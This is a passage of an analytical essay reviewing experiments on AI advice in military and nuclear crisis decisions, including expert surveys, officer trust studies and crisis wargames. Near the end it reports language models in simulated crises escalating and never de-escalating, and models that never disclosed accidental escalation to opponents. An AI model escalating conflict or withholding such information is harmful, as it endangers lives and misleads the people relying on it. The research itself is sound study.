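Staff can also do some of the thinking before a crisis, as Petrov did with his idea of how a nuclear war would begin. If they write down in advance what evidence they would expect to see in a real attack, they have in effect given their first answer without using any of the warning time.

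### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomised both time pressure and AI advice in an international-crisis scenario. The Belgian experiment varied both in a military setting, but its decisions were about individual drone strikes and took seconds. A head of government may have minutes or hours, and advisers who disagree. A longer deadline could have a different effect. It might leave time to question the AI, as Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts wanted to do, or just enough time to absorb its recommendation, as in the experiment by Cao and colleagues.

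Tao's nuclear scenario could be adapted to test how time pressure affects reliance on AI advice. Researchers would randomly assign participants to a short or long deadline, with or without the AI, and ask them to estimate the probability of an attack before and after the advice. The study would need many more participants than Tao's 113. If a reliable AI raises the launch rate from 9% to 31% when time is ample, the study would need about 870 participants to have a good chance of detecting that a shorter deadline increases the AI's effect by another 15 percentage points.

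## AI analysis and experts' willingness to use force

In Tao's experiment, people were more likely to launch a nuclear strike when an apparently reliable AI system recommended one than when they had no adviser. Governments already have human advisers, so it also matters how decisions change when AI does an analyst's work. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this with a survey experiment on US national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action in a crisis between states when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had.

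The study's abstract gives the direction of this effect but not its size. The Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, which summarises a talk by Lin-Greenberg, describes the respondents as national security practitioners. That makes them closer to real decision-makers than the students and members of the public in most other experiments. The study appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so its respondents had less experience of AI than officials have today.

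This result is compatible with Tao's because Tao compared AI advice with no advice, while Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg compared it with human advice. Tao found that 9% of people would strike with no adviser and 31% with an AI adviser. Suppose that 40% would strike if a human expert gave the same advice. AI advice would then make people more willing to strike than no advice, but less willing than human advice. The effect of AI on a government's restraint may therefore depend on whether it replaces human analysis or produces warnings that officials would not otherwise have had.

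### Why experts might hold back

An expert who holds back from using force may doubt the AI's analysis, want someone to confirm it, or worry about taking the blame for a war that an AI helped to start. These motives can lead to the same decision through different reasoning.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is about to attack, and would strike first if that chance rose above 60%. The official believes a human analyst detects 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 10% of cases where no attack is coming. By Bayes' rule, the analyst's warning raises the official's estimate to 79%, and the official strikes. If the official believes an AI system detects only 75% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 25% of cases where no attack is coming, a warning from the AI raises the estimate to only 56%, and the official holds back.

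An official who trusts the AI as much as the analyst would put the chance of an attack at 79% after hearing from either, but might still hold back when the analysis comes from the AI, for fear of blame. A 60% threshold for striking means that a needless strike is 1.5 times as bad as failing to prevent an attack. If having to explain why a machine's analysis led to war makes a needless strike four times as bad for the official as failing to prevent an attack, the threshold rises to 80%, and 79% is no longer enough.

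An official might also accept the 79% estimate and be willing to strike on it, but first ask an analyst to look at the raw data. A survey that offers only a choice between striking and not striking would record this as restraint, even though the official may act on the warning an hour later.

Researchers could distinguish these motives with a few extra questions:

| Reason for restraint | Estimated chance of attack | What should make the person readier to act |
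|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the analysis | Lower than with a human analyst | Evidence that the system is accurate |
| Demand for confirmation | Possibly the same | An independent check that supports the warning |
| Worry about accountability | The same | Authorisation from above, or a defensible record |

Someone may have all three motives at once, and high stakes can make them harder to tell apart. In the example, the official's distrust of the AI changes the decision only if the threshold for striking is between 56% and 79%. If the official would strike at anything above 50%, either warning would be enough. This could help explain why the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were most averse to AI recommendations when a strike threatened high collateral damage. They may have distrusted the system equally in every scenario but demanded more certainty when more civilians could die.

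Explanations reduced the Israelis' aversion. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) summary, apparently of the same study, more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups, and the researchers found no automation bias. This suggests that participants were reluctant to act on an analysis they couldn't examine, because extra detail should have made less difference if they had objected to machine advice as such. But they may also have worried about accountability, since an officer who can point to the underlying data has a better defence if a strike goes wrong. The researchers urge caution because this is a single study.

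People who consider themselves experts may be reluctant to use AI analysis even when they can examine it. In a controlled study for the National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when they worked with AI agents that explained their recommendations better. Yet self-described experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. The recommendations concerned user interface settings, which are very different from a decision about war.

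The form of an intelligence report can also make people more cautious, even without AI. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals and found that numerical probabilities made them less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. If an AI system reports a 70% chance of attack while a human analyst writes that an attack is "likely", the number could explain some of the difference in people's reactions, so a fair comparison would give both reports the same wording.

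### What confirmation would involve

In the Carnegie Endowment's Taiwan exercise, experts asked questions about the hypothetical AI assistant because they wanted to understand it before relying on it. As a result, it became "just another voice in the process", as Chivvis and Kavanagh put it. The experts' questions suggest that officials might also want to understand an AI assistant before relying on it.

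The exercise also suggests that AI can increase the checking it is supposed to reduce. A system that sorts through data also produces more of it, and officials must authenticate this output and combine it with what they already know. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that the United States could lose the initiative because of the delay. They also think the delay could be worthwhile if the assistant criticises the plan officials prefer or raises options they have missed.

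The experts could ask any number of questions, but they had no AI system to answer them. Their questions therefore do not show whether a good answer would have changed the group's decision, or whether officials who had used the system for years would have asked them. Chivvis and Kavanagh think training and earlier experience with the system could determine whether AI helps or harms.

More recent evidence suggests that officials still want humans to check AI analysis, even though AI has become much better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of current and former US national security officials, including retired generals and admirals. Intelligence analysis was among the most promising areas for AI according to 73% of them, though one said that AI "can make a good analysis better and a bad one worse". According to Cybersecurity Dive,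 many respondents also thought that AI models would always invent some facts, and that nobody could rely on them without detailed human checking.

These answers are opinions about AI in general, but they show how someone can be enthusiastic about AI analysis and still refuse to go to war based on it. The AI's role may also matter. The VCU Wilder School describes simulations by Christopher Whyte in which military and policy professionals asked for more intelligence when an AI had authority to decide, but behaved much closer to how they normally would when it was only an aid.

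There is less evidence about accountability. The Belgian cadets and officers who played drone operators felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had AI support, and feeling less responsible might make people more willing to use force. But the ratings measured only how responsible they felt, and someone can feel less responsible for a decision while still expecting to be blamed for it.

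### When the warning is true

Distrust of AI analysis can lead to restraint, which is valuable if the AI is wrong but can stop a government from responding to a real attack if the AI is right.

Suppose officials act on 70 of every 100 warnings from human analysts but only 50 of every 100 from an equally accurate AI system, and they can't tell which warnings are true. If 83% of the warnings are true, about 17 of the 20 extra AI warnings they ignore will be about real attacks and three will be false alarms. If only 16% are true, about three will be about real attacks and 17 will be false alarms. The same amount of distrust is therefore much more dangerous when tension is high and most warnings are true.

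When 83% of warnings are true, ignoring the 20 extra warnings does more good than harm only if a needless response is at least five times as bad as failing to respond to a real attack. Distrust of AI that applies equally to every response would therefore do the most damage by delaying precautions that do little harm if the warning is false.

Distrust can also make people less restrained, because they may doubt an AI system that finds no sign of an attack. In the earlier example, a human analyst's assurance that no attack is coming would lower the official's estimate from 30% to 4.5%. The same assurance from the distrusted AI would lower it only to 12.5%. An official who mobilises troops whenever the risk is above 10% would do so after hearing from the AI but not after hearing from the analyst. The rival might see the mobilisation as preparation for war.

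Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's finding therefore does not show that AI analysis generally calms a crisis. If the restraint comes from distrust of AI, officials should be less willing to use force when an AI, rather than a human analyst, reports a threat, and more willing when it reports none. If it comes from fear of blame for relying on a machine, they might be reluctant to act on either finding. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying both the analysis's conclusion and its source.

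How much trust an AI system deserves also changes over time. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* describes a life cycle in which people first overestimate how well a technology works, and so look less carefully for its errors. Conversely, officials who learned to doubt AI from the systems of 2022 could be too sceptical of a much more accurate successor, particularly if nobody shows them how it performs on cases like the one they face.

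### What war college officers trusted

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examined which features of an AI system would make people trust it, which the experts' restraint does not show. It used a conjoint experiment on officers at the US Army War College and the Naval War College in October 2023. Most of the officers were aged 36 to 55, and the US military will draw its future generals and admirals from this group. An earlier account, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reports nearly 100 usable responses from a convenience sample. Each officer rated nine scenarios, producing more than 800 ratings.

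The officers read about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology to fight an enemy of similar strength. The scenarios randomly varied nine attributes of the technology, including what it did, how accurate it was and how many civilians died. Officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attribute | Comparison | Change in trust |
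|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | Full instead of shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Soldiers saved | About 200 or more instead of 0–2 | Positive |
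| Platform | Ground or space instead of air | No clear effect |
| Other countries using it | Rivals or allies instead of Saudi Arabia | No clear effect |

These numbers are changes in an average trust rating, although the article describes them as changes in the probability of trust. A fall of 0.31 is about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale, and a rise of 0.11 is about 0.4 points.

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, partly because the scenarios varied them so widely. The highest level was over a thousand deaths, judging by the officers' comments. Precision varied only from "moderate" to "maximum", and an inaccurate system might have reduced trust much more. The figures therefore do not show that officers generally care three times as much about civilian deaths as about precision.

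Some of the officers' comments sound like firm requirements. One wanted accuracy above 95% for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". Another said that AI should never make the final decision to go ahead. A third would accept civilian deaths only if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. The combined effects are consistent with these comments, since full autonomy reduced trust especially sharply when the system carried out strikes.

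The average effects do not show that any one attribute is required, however, because a system's strength in one attribute could make up for weakness in another. Fully autonomous systems and systems with only moderate precision both had an average rating of 0.59, above the neutral point of 0.5. Only the highest level of civilian deaths brought the average below neutral, to 0.47. These averages suggest mild, conditional trust, whereas Lushenko wrote in 2024 that service members "question the merits" of working with AI.

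Officers also trusted systems that shared control with a human (0.68) more than systems that a human operated manually, so they did not simply prefer less AI. Lushenko emphasises international oversight more than the results support. The average rating was 0.67 with international regulation and 0.66 with American regulation, a difference that is not statistically significant, so having some regulation apparently mattered more than who imposed it.

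Lushenko also found that officers who thought Congress should approve the military's use of AI trusted it more, and suggested that approval could shield commanders from blame. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing that accountability matters. But the relationship is statistically weak (p < 0.10), and the study did not randomly assign these opinions, so officers who favour congressional approval may simply trust institutions more.

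### From the battlefield to the war room

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about trust in AI used for strategic decisions, but in the scenarios the technology is used in a war that has already begun, and nobody receives advice on whether to start a war or escalate one. The 2024 account describes the same experiment as a study of working with machines on the battlefield, which fits the scenarios better.

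Lushenko argues that senior officers probably use similar criteria at every level of war, because they must connect battlefield operations to strategic aims. He also cites a study of senior British officers that found largely similar criteria for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. But his work with Robert Sparrow shows that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. If they do, their trust in a targeting system may not predict their trust in a system that advises on war very well. Lushenko suggests that researchers who doubt the connection between these levels add scenarios explicitly about deterrence or ending a war.

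The scenarios also told officers how many civilians the technology had killed and how much it had contributed to the mission before they said whether they trusted it. In a crisis, an official has to decide whether to act on an AI warning before knowing the result. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how officers judge a system once they know its results than of what would persuade them to rely on its advice.

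The officers also had no human alternative to compare with AI. They trusted AI more for intelligence collection than for strikes, but they could still have trusted human analysts more than AI in either role. This result therefore does not contradict Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's finding.

### Trust and approval

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But the survey only asked officers to rate their trust, and people may approve of using a system they don't trust. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that AI was a big part of the future.

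In 2023, Sarah Kreps and colleagues, including Lushenko, proposed the term "trust paradox" for a willingness to use AI that exceeds people's trust in it. They studied the American public. According to Lushenko, the public supported AI more when it was more accurate and when machines had less control, but regulation made no difference. Regulation did increase trust among the war college officers. The results could differ because officers differ from the public or because trust differs from support, and comparing the two studies can't separate these explanations.

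Officials might reasonably support buying an AI system they distrust while refusing to go to war on its advice, because information that people are free to ignore can be useful even when it is often wrong. The AI warning that raised the official's estimate from 30% to 56%, for example, was too weak to justify a strike, but it could justify putting forces on alert or sending a reconnaissance aircraft.

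This reasoning holds only if officials can treat the output as weak evidence. Once a government has bought a system and built procedures around it, an officer may find it hard to disregard a warning, especially if superiors have publicly endorsed the system. Lushenko notes that officers may have no choice about adopting AI, and that commanders' expectations can influence how willingly subordinates accept it. An officer may then use the system in exercises and say that it is reliable while privately doubting it.

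Approval surveys would miss those doubts, and so might records of how often officers use the system in peacetime. The doubts might not appear until a warning calls for an irreversible action. Researchers could look for them earlier by asking the same officers whether the military should buy a system, how likely they think its warnings are to be true, and what they would do after receiving one. The answers could also help identify officers who approve of a system because they expect a colleague to check it. If everyone in a chain of command expects this, nobody may check it.

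## Reactions to a rival's AI: accidents, blame and signals

In a crisis, officials may also face a rival that uses AI. If the rival's drone kills soldiers or its software interferes in an election, officials have to judge who is responsible and what the rival intends. In the talk summarised by the Cato Institute, Lin-Greenberg pointed out that many theories of how states behave depend on what leaders believe about a rival's actions. AI could therefore change the course of a crisis by changing those beliefs.

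In the second experiment of their 2022 study, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg gave US national security experts a scenario in which a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops. The experts judged the accident more deserving of retaliation when the weapon was AI-enabled than when only human operators were involved. The same study had found that AI analysis on the American side made experts less willing to use force, so the effect of AI on their decisions depended on what the AI did and which side used it.

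Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that practitioners are less forgiving of AI systems than of humans who make similar mistakes. The abstract gives no figure for the difference. An expert could also think an accident deserves retaliation but advise against it because retaliating might start a war.

### Why an AI accident might seem worse

Experts may blame the rival's government for using the weapon at all. When a human operator fires by mistake, much of the blame can fall on that person. Software can't be punished, so the blame may pass to the people who decided to deploy it.

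Research on civilian harm offers some support for this. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), how much people blamed an AI system depended mostly on whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all. Their blame for developers was related to how much control they thought the developers had over the system's decision. Experts who reason this way would blame a government that programmed a weapon and released it.

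However, AI can draw blame away from the people who use it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. The experiment had no version with a human assistant, so it can't show whether participants would have blamed the user more for delegating to a person. A government also can't retaliate against a rival's software without retaliating against the rival.

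*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) found no general tendency to blame AI agents more or less than humans or groups such as corporations. AI agents received less blame when they caused harm than when they were lucky and caused none. This makes it less likely that the experts were simply inclined to blame machines in general, although judging a machine is different from judging the state that sent it.

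Experts may also doubt that the incident was an accident, since a government could attack deliberately and blame a malfunction. Suppose an official thinks that 10% of supposed accidents with human-operated weapons are deliberate attacks. If disguised attacks are three times as common with AI weapons, and real accidents are equally common with both, then 25% of supposed accidents with AI weapons are deliberate. But if real accidents are also three times as common with AI weapons, the figure is still 10%. The less reliable an official thinks AI weapons are, the easier it should be to believe that one malfunctioned.

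That unreliability is also a reason to fear another accident. Unlike a tired operator's mistake, which may never happen again, a software fault may be present in every weapon that runs the program. If 200 weapons share a fault and each independently has a 1% chance of firing wrongly in the next month, there is an 87% chance of at least one more incident. Retaliation might make the rival test its weapons more carefully, but it is an indirect way to prevent another accident, because the rival presumably didn't want the first one either. The more obvious response is to demand that the rival take the weapons out of service.

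Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some experts that intercepted communications prove the incident was an accident, and others that the rival has withdrawn the weapon. If experts who are told about the proof react the same way to AI and human accidents, doubt about intent probably explains the original difference. If those told about the withdrawal do, fear that the incident will happen again is a better explanation, though withdrawing the weapon could also reduce blame by showing regret. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment on public attitudes to "killer robots", similarly treats worries about accidents and about responsibility as separate factors.

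### Election interference by a "strategic" AI

Christopher Whyte's research seems to point in the opposite direction. *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem* (Whyte, 2025) used a simulation to study how security professionals respond to different kinds of AI in a crisis. According to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte works, almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia took part. The paper's abstract describes participants from across the United States, so it is unclear whether its results cover all four countries.

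The participants had to respond to a foreign government's interference in an election in their country. In one version, all the hackers were human. In another, AI helped the human hackers. In the third, a "strategic" AI program had orchestrated the interference.

People who faced the strategic AI doubted their training, hesitated to act and were more likely to ask for additional intelligence. Those in the other groups generally followed their training. The abstract describes the reaction to AI as "wariness of overstep", which suggests that participants feared doing too much.

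This caution may be reasonable, because training based on human opponents might not apply to an AI. Legal uncertainty could make officials more cautious. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, notes that the international rule against intervention assumes purposeful acts attributable to a state, and that algorithms lack motives. In Whyte's scenario a foreign government was behind the interference, but officials might still wonder whether it had ordered everything the AI did. Waiting to find out would give the interference more time to take effect.

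According to the Wilder School, experience and education influenced how people responded to AI-assisted hackers but made no difference when they faced the strategic AI. General training may therefore not prevent hesitation, although this study did not test training designed for facing a strategic AI.

A small group reacted very differently to the strategic AI, taking risks and acting against their training. These participants believed that AI could eventually replace their profession and human expertise in general. Whyte calls their outlook a "Great Machine" problem, meaning an exaggerated faith in the power of one technology. He compares it to the hope in the 1930s that radio waves would lead to death rays, when their practical use turned out to be radar.

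This belief may not have caused the recklessness. Whyte could randomly assign the type of threat, but not what participants already thought about AI. Those who expected AI to replace them may have been more inclined to take risks in general, or less committed to their profession's rules. Also, if one participant in ten held this belief, each version of the scenario would include only about 23 such people, and the margin of error on a comparison between two versions would be nearly 30 percentage points.

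### Whose AI was it?

Whyte's article "Bolts from the blue" has similar results but probably concerns AI on the participants' own side. In the simulations it reports, military and policy professionals asked for more intelligence when an AI had the authority to decide, but not when it was only an aid. They also hesitated and felt more uncertain when the AI had that authority.

Whyte's study is weak evidence of how people respond to a rival's AI, because the AI seems to have been on the participants' own side. The VCU Wilder School does not say so outright, but it describes an unfamiliar system that becomes "part of the toolbox" and, in one condition, supports the participants' decisions. Whyte also attributes their reactions to uncertainty about what the AI can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible, which are natural concerns about a system on one's own side.

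Two experiments on cyber conflict in *Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023) also suggest that it matters whether people think a human is involved. Decision-makers were willing to act on less information when they believed a human was involved, even if AI also provided input. This belief also reduced the advantage that technical expertise gave them in judging how useful and credible the input was.

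Together, these studies suggest that security professionals want more information when no human seems to be in control, whether the AI is theirs or the rival's. The studies come from the same researcher and use similar comparisons, so an independent replication would be valuable. Publicly emphasising human control might help a government reassure its rival, but it could also lead the government's own officials to check AI output less carefully.

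### Hesitant and punitive at once

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts were harsher towards a rival's AI, while most of Whyte's professionals were more hesitant. The results are compatible because the two experiments asked about very different situations:

| | Accident experiment | Election study |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A weapon killed American troops by accident | A foreign government interfered in an election |
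| What the AI did | Operated as part of the weapon | Orchestrated the interference |
| Harm | Deaths that had already occurred | Political interference, without reported deaths |
| Outcome measured | Whether the accident deserved retaliation | How participants acted and whether they sought more intelligence |

After a fatal accident, officials know which country's weapon killed the soldiers, so they can judge the rival harshly without predicting what its AI will do next. During election interference, officials have to choose a response while unsure what the AI can do and what it will do next, which gives them a reason to gather more information.

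The belief that AI is unpredictable could produce both reactions. An official who believes this may consider it reckless to put AI in a weapon, and so might say that an AI accident deserves a stronger response. The same belief may make the official slower to order that response, or to act against a campaign that an AI controls.

The difference in harm may matter too. People may want retaliation for American deaths and restraint after election interference even when AI plays the same role in both. A direct test would vary the type of harm and the involvement of AI separately, then ask each participant what response the incident deserves and whether to order it now. Without that test, we can't yet conclude that a rival's use of AI generally makes officials more aggressive or more cautious.

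### Showing that it was an accident

If officials judge AI accidents more harshly, a government whose weapon malfunctions has a strong reason to show that it did not intend the attack. Saying so may not be enough, since a government that attacked deliberately could say the same. In signalling theory, a message is informative only if an honest sender is more likely to send it than a dishonest one.

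A rival may doubt that an attack was an accident even when humans made the decision. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran rejected the American explanation that it was a mistake, but investigators could at least question the crew. With an AI weapon, there may be no operator who can explain the decision. The rival would have to rely on software and records controlled by the government it suspects, and that government may refuse to share them because they reveal how to defeat the weapon.

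Withdrawing the weapon is a more convincing signal because the rival gives up the use of it. Suppose officials think there is a 25% chance that the attack was deliberate. They also believe that 60% of governments would withdraw the weapon after a real accident, but only 10% would after an attack disguised as one. Their estimate then falls to about 5% if the rival withdraws the weapon and rises to 43% if the rival keeps it in service.

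But an innocent government may be unable to send this signal. If the faulty software runs its air defences, switching them off during a crisis would leave it open to attack. A government that depends heavily on AI could therefore look guilty because it can't withdraw the system.

One argument for treating AI accidents harshly is that if governments could escape punishment by blaming a malfunction, they would have less reason to test their weapons and more opportunity to disguise attacks as accidents. But retaliating for a real accident can start a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Requiring compensation or the withdrawal of the weapon could discourage carelessness with less risk of escalation, if the rival agrees.

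Governments also have to decide whether to disclose an accident. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. Accidental escalation occurred at least once in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that the action was unintended, though the models had been prompted to consider doing so. In some cases, the opposing model took the accident as evidence of its rival's character and overlooked the possibility of a mechanical failure. These games can't show how human leaders would behave, but officials who ask a language model to interpret an incident might get the same misreading.

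In *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability*, Horowitz proposes preparing for such incidents in peacetime through an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It would create a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning, and could build on existing US-China talks about maritime incidents.

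Such a forum could help most if governments also agreed beforehand what evidence to share after an accident. A refusal to share it would then be more informative than it is today. But a government planning a disguised attack could sign the agreement and falsify its records, so the agreement's value would depend on whether the other side could check them.

### Person or system?

Uncertainty about who or what made a decision also affects how a rival interprets actions that cause no harm. When a leader orders missile units onto alert, the order may reveal that the leader is preparing for war or is willing to risk one. If software raised the alert automatically, it reveals much less about the leader's intentions.

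Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a rival is planning an attack. A rival planning an attack would put its missile units on alert 80% of the time. If it had no such plan, a human commander would order an alert 10% of the time, but an automated system would trigger one 60% of the time because it reacts to many harmless events. An alert ordered by a human should raise the estimated chance that an attack is planned to 47%, while an automated alert should raise it to 13%. If officials think that a human and an automated system are equally likely to control the alerts, the right estimate after an alert is 20%.

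Officials who mistake an automated alert for a human order may prepare for an attack that nobody is planning. Conversely, if a leader orders an alert as a warning and the rival dismisses it as automatic, the leader may take a more dangerous step to make the message clear.

A government could reduce this confusion by announcing which actions always require a human order. The rival would need some reason to believe the announcement, and some governments may prefer ambiguity because it makes their plans harder to predict. A government might even automate a response to make a threat more credible. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies this idea to nuclear threats.

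### Crisis games with an unknown rival AI

Two crisis games provide the most direct evidence of how officials might respond when they don't know how a rival uses AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran them in early 2023 with 29 players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a dispute between two fictional nuclear powers over a small state allied with one of them.

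The players advised the ally's protector. The researchers randomly gave some of them an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and left those capabilities unknown to the rest. Everything else was the same for both groups, including the rival's moves, which the researchers had scripted to escalate over three rounds.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, the rival struck an airfield and a naval base, killing four of the protector's military advisers. In the third, it launched large conventional attacks on both allied countries, and its targets included the early-warning radars the protector would need to detect a nuclear strike.

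Most measures showed no statistically significant difference between the groups. They chose a similar mix of responses in the first round, with a similar average level of escalation. In the later rounds, they did not differ significantly in which parts of the rival's military network they wanted to attack or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

The exception was the strength of their military response in the third round. Players who knew about the rival's AI preferred limited strikes. Those who did not know about it chose a stronger conventional response, though still below the nuclear threshold, arguing that "escalating to de-escalate" could stop the war from growing and make up for what they did not know.

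The two groups also appeared to differ in the first round. Players with the intelligence estimate chose 10 responses at the lowest level of escalation, compared with 4 in the other group. Players without it chose more responses in the middle of the scale (60% against 36%), which CSIS interprets as probing the rival's capabilities and resolve. Each player made several choices after discussing the crisis with others, so these totals overstate the amount of independent evidence.

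The discussions partly resemble Whyte's results. The group facing unknown AI wanted more reconnaissance and diplomatic contact, to learn about the rival's AI and avoid misunderstandings. Some players worried that reconnaissance would undermine their efforts to calm the crisis, but the group decided it was worth the risk. The same uncertainty can also lead to caution first and aggression later. These players looked for information while there was still time for diplomacy, then used more force once the rival had launched a major attack.

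Both groups in the CSIS games faced a rival with AI, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing about its capabilities. CSIS takes the lack of difference between the groups on most measures as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. That conclusion is too broad without a group facing a rival that has no AI, which CSIS itself recommends adding.

The sample was also too small to rule out important effects. With about 14 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages could be as large as 36 points. The one significant result may also be due to luck. CSIS reports about six comparisons between the groups, and if they were independent, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one would appear significant even if the groups did not really differ.

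The rival's moves were scripted, so the games could not show whether probing made the crisis worse. A real rival might have mobilised in response to the reconnaissance, or given the players the reassurance they wanted. The results are therefore a reason to investigate whether uncertainty about AI causes escalation, but they do not show how likely that uncertainty is to lead to war.

### When forecasts feed on each other

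AI-generated forecasts could add another source of misunderstanding, though the experiments described here do not test this theoretical argument. An AI system might warn that a rival is preparing an attack, leading a government to disperse its aircraft. The rival's own system could classify the dispersal as preparation for a strike and recommend mobilising. The first system could then count the mobilisation as confirmation of its original warning.

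The error is to treat the rival's reaction as independent evidence. Suppose the first government's system initially estimates a 20% chance of attack, and mobilisation is normally four times as likely when a country plans to attack as when it does not. Seeing the rival mobilise would raise the estimate to 50%. But if the rival would have mobilised in response to the dispersal whatever its plans, the mobilisation provides no information about those plans and the estimate should stay at 20%.

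Forecasts may also hide ambiguity. In June 2025, Iran responded to American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar in a way that appeared designed to avoid casualties. An analyst who understood the context could see restraint in the attack, but a system that only classified actions as hostile or peaceful might miss it. Detailed scenarios could also mislead officials who see the same unlikely path to nuclear war so often that they begin to think it is likely.

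People can make all these mistakes without AI. Political scientists have long described the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations make another feel threatened. AI might make the problem worse by producing forecasts faster and presenting them with unjustified precision. But it might also help officials recognise a false alarm or consider peaceful explanations they would otherwise overlook.

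Some CSIS players feared that the rival's warning system would mistake extra reconnaissance for preparation to attack. Others expected an algorithm trained on past events to rate war as unlikely, because countries often increase reconnaissance without going to war. In a later round, some players warned against attacking the rival's communications, because an AI system without new information might give the rival's leaders even worse advice.

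## What AI advisers recommend and how it changes the human choice

Deferring to an AI adviser escalates a crisis only if the adviser recommends escalation. If Tao's reliable AI had recommended waiting instead of a nuclear strike, the people who deferred to it would have waited. To predict how an adviser will affect a crisis, we need to know both what it recommends and how readily people follow it.

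A simple model combines the two. Suppose an official leans towards escalation or restraint before hearing from the AI:

- *h* is the chance that the official, deciding alone, would escalate.
- *d* is the chance that the AI contradicts an escalatory leaning, and *a* is the chance that the official then yields.
- *u* is the chance that the AI contradicts a restrained leaning, and *b* is the chance that the official then yields.

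P(escalate) = *h*(1 − *d*·*a*) + (1 − *h*)·*u*·*b*

The first term covers officials who leaned towards escalation and kept that view, and the second covers those who leaned towards restraint until the AI's advice changed their minds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *h* = 0.2, *d* = 0.3, *a* = 0.5, *u* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2. The AI talks the official out of escalating in 3% of crises and into it in 8%, so the chance of escalation rises from 20% to 25%. It rises even though the official is much easier to talk out of force than into it, because the official starts out restrained in 80% of crises. The AI therefore has four times as many opportunities to argue for force as to argue for restraint.

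Deference moves decisions further toward whatever the adviser tends to recommend. In the example, if officials yielded to the AI twice as often, whether it advised escalation or restraint, the chance of escalation would rise from 25% to 30%. But if the AI contradicted restrained officials only 10% of the time, the chance would be about 19%, and doubling officials' deference would lower it to 17%.

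In the example, *a* is larger than *b* because the drone operators in Holbrook's study yielded more readily to advice against killing than to advice to kill. Tao's results imply a similar *b*, since about a quarter of the people who would otherwise have held back launched a strike when the reliable AI advised it.

The model leaves out the confidence people gain when an AI's advice matches their own view, and it reduces a crisis to one yes-or-no decision. It also needs values for *d* and *u*, which depend on the AI system and on the person it advises. Nobody appears to have measured these for a real adviser in a crisis. The nearest evidence comes from tests of what language models choose in simulated crises.

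### What language models choose

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues drew attention to the subject in 2024 by testing five language models that are now several generations old. In each simulation, a single model played all eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions. According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models escalated early and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. The most escalatory was a raw version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained on human ratings of its answers. The others were the ordinary GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2.

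*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The experts played in 48 teams, and each team recommended actions to the president in two moves. Between the moves, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams in the same game.

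GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the new weapon for automated targeting. In the second move, there was no clear pattern of the models escalating more or less than the experts. *AI Arms and Influence* cites this study as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but these results don't support a claim that strong.

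Some of the aggression may have come from the president's instructions. In the briefing, the president told players to protect American service members first, then the carrier group, and only then to avoid escalation. When the briefing included these priorities, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often, and the two newer models were less likely to hold fire. A model that puts lives ahead of avoiding escalation is arguably doing what the president asked.

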